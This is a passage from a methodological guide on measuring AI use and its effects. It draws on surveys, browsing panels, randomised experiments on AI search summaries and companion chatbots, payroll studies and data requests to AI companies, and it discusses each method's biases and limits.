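People can answer the question about summaries accurately only if they notice that AI wrote the text. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 72 percent of adults under 30 said they read AI summaries, compared with 38 percent of those 65 and over. Some of this difference is probably real, but the older group was also twice as likely to be unsure. The survey can't distinguish people who never get a summary from people who read one without realising it.

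The tense of a survey question can also affect the result. In 2024 Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and 33 percent said they had. In 2026 it asked whether they ever use one, and 49 percent said they do. The older wording counts people who tried ChatGPT once and gave up, but the newer wording probably does not. The change should therefore have lowered the figure, which makes the rise more convincing.

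Even a large survey finds few users of a less common product. Pew asked half its sample about Claude, and 6 percent, or roughly 150 people, said they use it. That is enough to estimate how many Americans use Claude, but too few people to learn much about what they do with it.

### AI use at work

Two probability surveys asked about AI at work in February 2026. Half of the 23,717 employees in Gallup's survey used AI in their role at least a few times a year (Kemp, 2026, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). In Pew's survey, 38 percent of working adults used chatbots for tasks at work.

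Both figures can be right. Gallup asked about AI in general, while Pew asked only about chatbots and put the work question only to people who had already said they use them. An accountant whose software drafts entries with AI, but who never opens a chatbot, could count as a user in Gallup's survey but would not in Pew's. How often someone must use AI to count as a user makes a bigger difference than either of these choices. In Gallup's February survey, 28 percent of employees used AI at least a few times a week and 13 percent used it daily, so a journalist could accurately report AI use at work as 13, 28 or 50 percent.

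Trends are more reliable than levels when the question stays the same. *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp, 2025) put daily use at 8 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and use at least a few times a year at 40 percent. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the same figures at 16 and 53 percent by August 2026. Daily use doubled while the broader measure grew by a third, which suggests that much of the recent growth came from existing users using AI more often.

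Employees know less about their employer's use of AI than about their own. In the third quarter of 2025, Gallup added a "don't know" option to its question on whether the respondent's organisation had integrated AI, and it warns against comparing results from before and after the change. Kemp (2026) reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that one in five employees was still unsure in the second quarter of 2026.

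The August figure, 49 percent, is also a share of employees. Gallup's page at one point presents it as a share of organisations, which could be a very different number. If one company with 1,000 staff has adopted AI and 100 companies with 10 staff each have not, half of all employees work for an adopter, but only 1 percent of companies are adopters.

### A browsing panel and Google's AI summaries

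A browsing panel avoids the problems that memory and question wording cause in surveys. *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2025) is a Pew study based on one. The research company Ipsos recruited the panel's members from a random sample of addresses, and they agreed to install an app that tracks their browsing. Pew started with 1,254 members who had answered a survey in late 2023. By March 2025, 900 remained, because some had left, some had refused to share individual data and some were inactive. Pew weighted the 900 to match the adult population.

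The data recorded the addresses and times of 2.5 million page visits, but not the pages themselves. In April, Pew reran the panel's 68,879 different Google searches through a scraping service and saved the results. It then classified what each person did after searching by comparing the next address they visited with the links on the saved results page.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports that Google showed an AI summary, which it calls an AI Overview, for 18 percent of the searches. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1 percent of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 16 percent of visits to other pages.

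### Why the gap in clicks is not by itself an effect

Google doesn't choose at random which searches get a summary. In the Pew data, summaries appeared for 60 percent of searches that began with a question word and 8 percent of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop usually wants to visit its website, while someone who asks how long to boil an egg might not have clicked on a link even without a summary.

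An invented example shows how misleading the comparison could be. Suppose that people make 1,000 searches for a particular website and click 20 percent of the time, and ask 1,000 factual questions and click 5 percent of the time. Summaries have no effect on anyone. If Google shows them for 5 percent of the website searches and half of the questions, the click rate with a summary is

(50 × 0.20 + 500 × 0.05) / 550 = 6 percent,

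and without one it is

(950 × 0.20 + 500 × 0.05) / 1,450 = 15 percent.

This is close to the gap that Pew observed, with no effect at all.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalyzed the same data with a statistical model that adjusted for the length of the search, whether it began with a question word, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and each person's general tendency to click. Pages with summaries still had fewer clicks, although the gap narrowed for longer searches. The adjustment strengthens the finding, but searches of equal length and similar grammar can still have different purposes, so the paper rightly makes no causal claim.

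An experiment can settle the question by removing summaries at random. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment that did this with a browser extension in early 2026. On searches that triggered a summary, users who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for users whose extension hid it. On searches that triggered no summary, users with the ordinary version of Google made 0.63.

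The simple comparison that Pew had to make, 0.38 against 0.63, gives a fall of 40 percent. The experimental comparison, 0.38 against 0.61, gives 38 percent. The simple comparison was therefore nearly right in this sample because the kind of search had little influence on the average number of clicks, but researchers could not have learned this from browsing data alone.

### How often people click at all

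The sources agree much less on how often a Google search leads to a click:

| Source | People and period | Share followed by a click |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 900 US adults on their own devices, March 2025 | 8% with a summary, 15% without |
| Shi and colleagues | US households on desktop computers, October 2024 to July 2025 | 31% of all searches |
| Agarwal and Sen | Active US users of Chrome on desktop computers, early 2026 | 28% with a summary, 50% without |

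The household figure comes from *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026), which used a panel run by the measurement company Comscore. UCLA Anderson Review cites another estimate, that as many as 68 percent of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to an outside website. The marketing research firm SparkToro made that estimate using data from the traffic-measurement company Similarweb.

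Pew's method may partly explain its much lower rate. Pew saved the search results weeks after the searches. If a link that someone clicked in March had dropped off the first page by April, Pew would have recorded that person as leaving Google for another site. A result that opens in a phone app, such as a video, could look like the end of a session. The extension avoided both problems because it recorded the page as the user saw it, along with each click. But its users all browsed heavily on a computer and may click more than most people.

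These errors probably affect pages with and without summaries to a similar extent, so the ratio between their click rates is more trustworthy than either rate alone. The click rate with a summary was 53 percent of the rate without one in Pew's data and 56 percent in the experiment's ordinary group. Google could establish the actual rates with its own figures, which the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch has requested.

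The share of searches with a summary has also risen since Pew's study, which put it at 18 percent. It was 42 percent in Agarwal and Sen's sample, and *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites a Similarweb estimate of 43 percent for mid-2026, up from 15 percent a year earlier. An estimate of today's total loss of clicks based on Pew's figure would therefore be much too low.

### Clicks from ChatGPT

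Shi and colleagues also used the Comscore panel to compare ChatGPT with Google. They could not read prompts, so they reconstructed sessions from the web addresses of conversations, counting a new session whenever more than an hour passed between page loads. They treated a visit to an outside website as coming from ChatGPT if the browser had recorded ChatGPT as the referring page.

Users visited at least one other site from 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1 percent of Google searches. The difference remained within households that used both services. Over ten months, 74 percent of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit to another site from it. Many sessions gave users no reason to visit one, because people also use ChatGPT to write or calculate.

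Counting visits instead of sessions gives a different impression. The panel recorded 168,111 outside visits from ChatGPT and 409,133 sessions, or 0.41 visits per session, compared with 0.51 visits per search for Google. If the recorded visits all belong to the recorded sessions, a small number of ChatGPT sessions produced many visits each. Publishers need the number of visits to know how much traffic ChatGPT sends, but the share of sessions with an outside visit is the relevant measure of whether users typically look at the sources. Neither measure compares individual questions, because a ChatGPT session can contain many.

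### Records that other businesses hold

Many businesses record some AI use as a by-product of their work. A model router, which passes developers' requests to different AI models, can count requests by model, but it has no record of people who use ChatGPT's own app. A payment firm can count subscriptions but not free use. A network operator can tell that a phone contacted an AI service, but encryption hides the conversation. A parental-control app covers only children whose parents installed it. Payroll firms hold data on jobs and wages, which economists use to look for AI's effects on employment.

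Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) uses search records from the marketing agency's clients. According to WrittenlyHub's *The 61% AI Overview CTR Drop Isn't What It Looks Like* (2026), the data cover 53 brands, 5.47 million search queries and 2.43 billion appearances in ordinary search results between January 2025 and February 2026. Pew's panel made only 68,879 different searches. But the agency sells advice on how to appear in search results, so it gains when companies worry about AI summaries. The data also cover only its clients' websites.

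These records show how a falling click rate can be mistaken for a loss of clicks. In September 2025, pages cited in AI summaries appeared 15.8 million times and received 398,798 clicks, a rate of 2.52 percent. In October they appeared 33.1 million times and received 400,271 clicks, a rate of 1.21 percent. The rate halved because Google showed summaries citing the brands on many more searches, while the number of clicks barely changed.

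The comparison group can also change. Seer Interactive reports that the click rate on searches without a summary rose from 2.8 percent in January 2025 to 3.8 percent in February 2026. This may reflect a change in the mix of searches rather than in people's willingness to click. As Google adds summaries to more of the questions it can answer on the page, the searches left without one are increasingly those that require a visit to a website.

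Publishers have a stronger interest in what their own records show. *From Crisis to Renewal* (Böswald, Powell and Calnan, 2025) relays a claim by a group of news outlets to the UK competition authority that AI summaries had cut their click rates by 89 percent, more than twice the average effect in the experiment. The figure could be accurate for certain pages, but outlets asking a regulator to act have a strong incentive to present their worst cases.

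Commercial records are most useful when the seller has no stake in the answer. On 31 August 2026, Google gave all websites a setting to keep their pages out of AI summaries without losing their place in ordinary search. Only a site's owner can see whether the setting is on. Liu therefore used archived results pages from two companies that sell search data, DataForSEO and Serpstat, to look for sites that still ranked in the top ten but no longer appeared as sources in the summaries.

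A week after the change, summaries were still citing more than 99.5 percent of 14,871 sites that had blocked AI companies' data-collecting software. By mid-November there was still no sign of sites leaving in larger numbers. One site that had announced it was using the setting disappeared from the summaries as expected, which suggests the method would have detected others. However, the main archive captured each search only every six to ten weeks and favoured popular searches, so it could miss a short trial or a small site. The result also does not show whether publishers are content with the summaries or stay because leaving would give their place to a competitor.

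### People, devices and products that the data miss

Coverage error arises when a data source leaves out part of the population and that part differs from the rest. If a source covers a share *c* of all use, its error is

(1 − *c*) × (average for covered use − average for missing use).

If half of all ChatGPT sessions took place on phones and only 2 percent of those led to an outside visit, Comscore's desktop figure of 5.4 percent would be 0.5 × 3.4 = 1.7 percentage points too high for ChatGPT as a whole.

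Google use gives some idea of how much a browsing panel misses. In the Comscore data, about 49 percent of active households searched Google in a given month. Far more American households than that use Google, so the panel must miss much of the searching done on phones and other computers. ChatGPT reached at most about 7.9 percent of the households in a month, which is presumably also far too low. By these figures, one household used ChatGPT for every six that used Google, but this ratio is right only if the panel misses the same proportion of each service's users.

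Pew's browsing panel covered only web browsers on devices that members had registered, including phones and tablets. Chapekis and colleagues found that 13 percent of the panel visited the website of a chatbot or similar AI tool in March 2025. In a Pew survey that ended on 2 March, 34 percent of adults said they had ever used ChatGPT. Some of those people did not use it in March, and others used the phone app or a work computer, but the two figures don't show how many belong to each group.

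Workplace use is especially easy to miss. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a 70-year-old Home Depot employee who consults an AI assistant on his own phone about once an hour during his shift. Neither his employer's software records nor a desktop panel would capture this. A survey could, if he thinks of it as using AI at work. AI built into other products is hard to measure with any of these methods. A panel may record that someone opened a word processor but not that its AI feature rewrote a paragraph, and a survey may miss this too because the person may not think of the feature as AI.

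Surveys and browsing panels exclude some people. Ipsos doesn't invite households to its browsing panel if they had no internet service before it recruited them. Pew's and Gallup's samples contain only adults, so they don't cover chatbot use among teenagers. Studying teenagers usually requires a separate sample and a parent's permission, and teenagers whose parents refuse may use chatbots differently from those whose parents agree. Teenagers may also be less candid about using chatbots for companionship if a parent is in the room.

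### A representative survey as the denominator

Despite these weaknesses, researchers using the other methods still need a representative survey, because it counts people. Companies count accounts and conversations, and one person may have several accounts and hundreds of conversations. Anthropic's figure for election questions, 0.51 percent of US conversations in one week, could come from many people who asked once or from a few who asked many times. A survey can estimate how many people asked, including those who used a competitor's product.

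A survey can also help correct a sample of donated conversations. In Pew's survey, 20 percent of chatbot users said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Researchers can ask donors the same question in the same words. If 35 percent of donors say they do, researchers can match Pew's share by giving each of them a weight of 0.20/0.35, or 0.57, and each of the others a weight of 0.80/0.65, or 1.23. Weighting by age and gender alone would not correct the sample if people who use chatbots for emotional support or advice are more willing to donate at every age.

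This weighting works only if donors and survey respondents answer with equal candour. Donors may admit to more because they know the researchers are about to read their conversations. In that case, 35 percent overstates the difference between donors and other users, and the weights overcorrect. The survey must also cover the same population as the donors. Pew's 20 percent describes American adults who use any chatbot, so it would be the wrong target for donors in India or users of Character.AI.

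## Studies of cause and effect that need no company permission

Surveys, browsing panels and donated conversations can show that heavy chatbot users are lonelier than other people, but not why. Time with chatbots may replace time with friends, lonely people may turn to chatbots, or something else, such as a move to a new city, may cause both. Companies' own logs have the same weakness, because they don't record what would have happened to users without the product.

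Suppose that heavy users average 60 on a loneliness scale and non-users average 50. If the heavy users would have averaged 57 without chatbots, the gap splits into two parts:

60 − 50 = (60 − 57) + (57 − 50).

Suppose people who use chatbots average 60 points on some measure, people who don't use them average 50, and the users would have averaged 57 without chatbots. The chatbots then caused 3 points of the 10-point gap, and the other 7 reflect who chooses to use them. Researchers can get the 60 and the 50 from records, but nobody can observe the 57, so they have to estimate it from a comparison group.

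Following the same people over time helps separate cause from effect, but it doesn't settle the question. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* covers more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. Increases in chatbot use predicted increases in emotional isolation, which the researchers measured with a single question. Chatbot use did not predict lower scores on a broader measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and urge caution.

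Long studies also lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached only 439 of them (37 percent) about a year later. It links sustained companionship with a chatbot to lower well-being, and uses a Heckman correction to adjust for the missing participants. But even if nobody had left the study, the link could have another cause. For example, a relationship with another person that slowly deteriorates could increase someone's chatbot use in spring and their loneliness in autumn.

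### Changing a feed inside the browser

Random assignment solves the problem because only chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups would have had about the same average outcome if nobody had been treated. A company can randomise on its own servers, and outsiders can do it in the browsers of people who consent. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to the method. A browser extension captures the feed the platform sends, reorders or edits the posts, and can add the researchers' own survey questions before the user sees the page.

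Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this method on X in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). In the summer of 2024, they recruited American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Their extension sent each person's feed to a server, where an AI model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence. They classified a post as polarizing if it showed at least four signs.

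For the first three days, the extension did not change the order of posts. For the next seven, it moved polarizing posts down the feeds of one randomly chosen group. In a parallel experiment, it added extra polarizing posts to another group's feeds. Each experiment had a control group whose feed order stayed the same. Every group had the same delay of about three seconds when opening the feed, so slower loading can't explain the results.

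Of 1,662 people who qualified, 1,256 finished. They rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer polarizing posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95 percent interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (−4.79 to −0.17). Both intervals only just exclude zero, but the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as expected, which is better evidence than either result alone. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with roughly three years of change in American partisan hostility.

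About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few could have tailored their answers to what the researchers wanted. However, the study included only people whose feeds were at least 5 percent political, and asked them to use X's website every day. The effect is probably smaller for someone who mainly follows sport.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. For example, the rankings promoted posts that might appeal to both parties or added news from reliable sources. Across all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly. The team found no effect on well-being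 or knowledge of the news.

Stray and colleagues' study is the better guide to lasting effects, but many people dropped out. More than 17,000 people installed the extension, 9,386 entered the analysis, and 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout rates were similar across groups, which helps keep the comparison between rankings fair, but the results still describe only people willing to keep a research extension on their computer.

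Drop-out distorts results more when it differs between groups. Agarwal and Sen's experiment on Google's AI summaries used software to randomly assign 1,065 people to ordinary Google, a version without the summaries, or AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Many people in the AI Mode group left, and others installed extensions to avoid it. Those who stayed probably liked AI Mode more than those who left, so Agarwal and Sen treat that group's results as exploratory.

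In the comparison between the other two groups, hiding the summaries changed neither how often people searched nor how satisfied they were with the results. Agarwal and Sen add in a later summary that when people clicked on a result, they stayed on the site about as long with the summaries as without them. This is evidence against Google's claim that the summaries send websites higher-quality visits.

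### Chatbots that researchers run themselves

Researchers who want to vary a chatbot's personality can run their own chatbot. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They added a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity and varied its strength to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to openly seeking a relationship.

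Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot, some warmer than others, and to either personal or political topics. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89 percent finished. The warmer versions made people sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. People initially rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but that gap shrank to 4 points.

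The warmer versions made no measurable difference to emotional health. The estimate was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but a very small average effect. But this estimate compares warm chatbots with cold ones, and both could be better or worse than no chatbot. Kirk and colleagues also studied 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot only once, but they didn't randomly assign people between the two studies, so the comparison between repeated and single use is weaker evidence.

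To answer that question, a trial needs a group without a chatbot, and the 981-person trial that OpenAI took part in had none. Li's *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* describes a trial that included such a group. For two weeks, 296 first-semester university students either texted a fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote a short journal entry each day. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at around 9 percent.

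The trial is too small to rule out a modest benefit from the chatbot. With three equal groups of about 99 students, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is

1.96 × √(2/99) = 0.28 standard deviations,

or somewhat less if the analysis adjusts for how lonely students were at the start. This is more than five times the margin in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) likewise reports that using a chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness after three weeks, compared with playing word games. People in the chatbot group wanted more contact with others on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21.

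The three trials suggest that using a chatbot for a few minutes a day has little effect on the average person's loneliness over several weeks. They are much weaker evidence about people who choose to talk to a companion chatbot for hours every night. An ethics board would probably not let researchers assign anyone to such heavy use.

### Staggered releases and difference-in-differences

Companies and governments sometimes change access to AI suddenly in one place and not another. Google made AI summaries a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France that year. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used this difference to measure the effect on visits to Wikipedia. Wikipedia's parent organisation publishes how many visits each article receives from search engines, so the researchers didn't need Google's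 data.

They took 499,927 articles that exist in both English and German and compared the five months before the release with the eight months from May 2024. The table shows average monthly visits per article:

| Edition | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | 0.843 |
| German | 624 | 557 | 0.892 |

English traffic fell by about 16 percent. But German traffic fell by 11 percent, although few of its readers had the summaries by default. Difference-in-differences uses the German change to estimate what would have happened to English traffic anyway:

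0.843 / 0.892 = 0.945.

This is a fall of about 5.5 percent. With French articles as the comparison, it was 4.8 percent.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed in the same way without the treatment, which here has to mean by the same percentage. Subtracting the changes in raw visits would give a loss of 663 − 67 = 596 visits per English article, or 14 percent, mostly because English articles started with almost seven times as many visits.

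English and German traffic moved closely together before May 2024, which supports the assumption that they would have continued to do so without Google's summaries. But nobody can observe what English traffic would have done after that date without them. OpenAI released GPT-4o in the same week that Google introduced the summaries. If English readers then switched to ChatGPT faster than German readers, the method would count their lost visits as an effect of the summaries.

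The 5.5 percent average also includes many readers who never saw a summary. Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers account for the whole effect, their visits fell by about 0.055/0.40, or 14 percent. Agarwal and Sen's experiment found a fall of 38 percent for searches with a summary, which works out to about 16 percent across all searches in their sample. The 14 and 16 percent figures could have been further apart, because summaries were less common in 2024.

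### Italy's ban and AI outages

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT from the start of April 2023 until late that month, citing privacy. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it.

Less experienced Italian developers became about 10 percent more likely to produce any output in the first two working days, and the quality of their work improved. Experienced developers' overall output didn't clearly change, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that ChatGPT could slow beginners down on complex tasks, perhaps because they struggled to spot its mistakes.

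But the study measures the effect of the ban, not the effect of losing ChatGPT. Some developers had never used ChatGPT, and others got around the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location. Suppose 30 percent of the less experienced developers had used ChatGPT and half of those got around the ban. Only 15 percent would then have lost access. To raise the average by 10 percent, the ban would have had to make those people about 10/0.15, or 67 percent, more likely to produce output. The true shares are unknown, but an effect that large is hard to believe. Chance or some other event in Italy that week may explain part of the result.

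An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), shows that output in Italy and the comparison countries followed similar patterns on the working days before the ban, but a few days is a short check of parallel trends. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares Italy with France and Portugal and continues until after the ban ended, which makes its design stronger because a real effect of losing access should disappear when access returns.

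Outages provide many short interruptions instead of one. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026 and combined it with records from Ethereum, a public blockchain where anyone can see new trading programs and the trades they make. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of addresses releasing new trading programs was about a third lower than normal. It was similarly low two days later and rebounded on the third day.

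Existing programs kept trading as usual, and releases of non-trading programs didn't fall. This makes a general problem with the blockchain an unlikely explanation, and the study is good evidence that these developers depend on AI to write code. The rebound suggests that they delayed at least some of the work rather than abandoning it.

Outage studies can miss lasting benefits, however. Wu cites a study in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept working faster even when it was down. An outage study alone would have found no effect there, although the staff had apparently learned something from using the assistant.

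### Young workers in exposed jobs

An AI company's logs don't show who failed to get a job, so economists study this with payroll and government records. The best-known American study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), now revised with data to June 2026. It uses anonymised monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees at a fixed set of firms.

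The researchers matched job titles to standard occupations and scored each occupation's exposure to AI by how many of its tasks a language model could help with or take over. They divided the occupations into five groups by exposure and followed employment in each age group from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall had been 15 percent in July 2025. It came from reduced hiring rather than more people leaving, and older workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 percent.

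Comparing ages is the best feature of this design, because if exposed industries were simply in decline, experienced workers should have suffered too. But a general hiring slowdown hurts new workers most, whatever its cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that they find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, where people in exposed and less exposed occupations start work at more similar ages.

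Critics objected as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The revision acknowledges several serious weaknesses. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations was already following different trends before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the most difference, halving this to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, with a standard error of nearly 6, so chance could explain the remainder. This doesn't show that AI had no effect, because AI may be good at the kind of knowledge that people learn at college, in which case adjusting for education removes part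 of the effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results are descriptive and not causal.

The payroll records also don't show whether anyone used AI, so the researchers relied on data that Anthropic publishes about Claude to connect the decline with actual use. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly had Claude do tasks for them, but not consistently in occupations where people mostly worked with it. Even this study therefore depends partly on what a deploying company chooses to release.

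### A Danish study with a different result

In a study first released in 2025, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. They found little effect on either.

Knowing who uses AI helps, but people and firms choose whether to adopt it, so adopters may already have differed from non-adopters. Survey answers can also be wrong. If a fifth of the people in each group belong in the other, the measured difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the true one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that firms may change their hiring in anticipation of AI before adopting it.

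The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The American study also found no widespread job losses, and the change it did find was in employment rather than base pay. An employer who stops hiring beginners may leave the pay and hours of existing staff unchanged. Denmark's labour market also differs from America's, and the Danish research dates from 2025, before the American gap widened further in 2026. The Danish result is good evidence against large early effects on the pay of people who use chatbots, but weaker evidence about young people looking for their first job.

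### When the comparison group is affected too

All these designs assume that the treatment doesn't affect the comparison group. Suppose that 100 job applicants use AI and 100 don't, and that AI helps 10 of the users get jobs that would otherwise have gone to 10 of the non-users. Employment rises by 10 percentage points among users and falls by 10 among non-users. A study that compares the two groups would report an effect of 20 points, although the number of jobs hasn't changed.

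The payroll study may have this problem. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a less exposed occupation lowers employment in the more exposed group and raises it in the less exposed group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between exposure groups, but a graduate's first job doesn't count as a switch. In their data, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9 percent.

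Feed experiments that change the ranking only for individual participants may understate the effect of changing it for the whole platform. Stray and colleagues changed what participants saw on their computers but not on their phones, and the participants' friends still used the ordinary ranking. They expect a larger effect if a platform adopted the new ranking for everyone, because people would write different posts to suit it. That is plausible, but people could also learn to exploit the new ranking.

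Some effects reach everyone, so a trial that compares individuals cannot measure them. If AI summaries take enough visitors from a news site that it closes, people who never see a summary lose the site too. Agarwal and Sen's experiment lasted two weeks, and both groups could still visit the same websites. To study closures, researchers would have to compare whole markets or countries over several years. They would have far fewer cases, and many other things would change in the meantime.

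## Usage data requested from companies or obtained by regulators and courts

Experiments can measure how a chatbot affects the people who take part, but only the deploying company can count how many of its users are in a similar position. Outsiders can ask the company for such figures. If it refuses, a regulator or a court can sometimes force it to answer, and public-records laws cover the conversations of officials. (In the EU, approved researchers also have a legal claim of their own.) The routes differ in who sees the data and what anyone else can check:

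| Route | Who sees the records | What becomes public | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary publication | Company staff, sometimes invited researchers | What the company chooses | Rarely |
| Public-records request | Whoever asks | The conversations, less any redactions | Yes, by requesting the same records |
| Regulator's order | The regulator's staff | A report, which may or may not name companies | Only the parts they can test themselves |
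| Court discovery | The other side's lawyers and experts | Rulings, and filings with parts blacked out | No, but the other side can |

### What a useful request asks for

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to report on chatbots that can act as companions. Others could copy its *Order to File a Special Report*, which covers every month since January 2022. Each company had to state, by age group, how many people used its product, how many chat sessions users held and how long they spent on it. For sessions and time, the order also required the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles. The 95th percentile shows the minimum use among the heaviest 5 percent of users, a group that an average can hide.

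The FTC also asked for monthly complaints by topic, the signals that trigger a safety review, and the prevalence of sexually themed output. Perhaps its most valuable demand was for all research on links between the product and harm, including A/B tests, which are a company's own randomised trials of different versions of its product.

Usage figures depend on how each company defines what it counts. If one company ends a session after ten minutes of inactivity and another after an hour, the first will report more sessions for the same behaviour. The FTC therefore required each company to explain what it counts as a session. But it did not define "sexually themed", so each company could apply its own classifier, and the seven answers may not be comparable.

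The order covers only users in the United States and doesn't require counts by language or task. A request for data on a chatbot's general use should specify counts by language, task and country. Counts by language would show, for example, whether safety warnings appear less often in languages that the company's classifiers handle badly.

### Totals or conversations

A company can respond to a data request with a table of totals or a sample of conversations. Totals protect privacy better, but they cover only the categories chosen in advance. Suppose that 10 percent of conversations come from teenagers and 10 percent trigger a self-harm warning. From those two figures, a researcher can't tell whether all of the warnings came from teenagers' conversations or none did. To find out, the researcher would have to ask for the number of teenagers' conversations that triggered a warning, or obtain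 conversations labelled with the user's age group and whether a warning appeared.

Totals also hide classification errors. Researchers can measure how often the company's classifier is wrong by reading a sample of conversations. A sensible compromise is to request totals for all conversations and a small random sample to check the classifier.

In either case the company should state its sampling rule. Suppose that 90 people have one conversation a month and 10 people have 90 each. The heavy users make up 10 percent of a random sample of users but 91 percent of a random sample of conversations, because they have 900 of the 990 conversations. The company should also state which accounts and dates it left out, and whether users had already deleted some of the conversations.

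### What companies have offered

In late 2023, the NYU Center for Social Media & Politics urged AI companies to make it easy for users to donate their conversations. Its researchers argued that companies would benefit too, because otherwise most public evidence about chatbots would come from people trying to make them fail. Later donations showed that the researchers were too optimistic about privacy. They had thought that chatbots avoid a problem with social media feeds, which contain other people's posts.

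Nicholas proposed a "Share your data with researchers" option in 2024. He also wanted companies to ask experts in areas such as health care and education which figures would help them, then report how people use chatbots in those areas. At the time, ChatGPT let users download their conversations, but Gemini, Claude, Grok and Microsoft's chatbot did not.

Companies had commercial reasons to withhold usage data, as well as privacy concerns. Nicholas cites a team at UC Berkeley that used 70,000 shared ChatGPT conversations to train a competitive model for about $300. Rivals could use conversations released for research in the same way.

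Companies have since met some of these requests. Users of Claude and Grok can export their conversations too, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish regular usage figures. But those figures cover much less than the FTC's list. OpenAI's monthly series, for example, includes only accounts with a declared age of at least 18, so it can't show how teenagers use ChatGPT. A company can also change or drop a voluntary figure when it becomes embarrassing.

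### Officials' conversations

Freedom of information laws let people request records that public bodies hold, and these can include chatbot conversations. In March 2025, New Scientist published details from the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. His department had refused an earlier request that also covered his personal use.

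Later that year, the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations from Everett and Bellingham, two cities in Washington State. City staff had used ChatGPT for work such as drafting policy documents and emails to residents.

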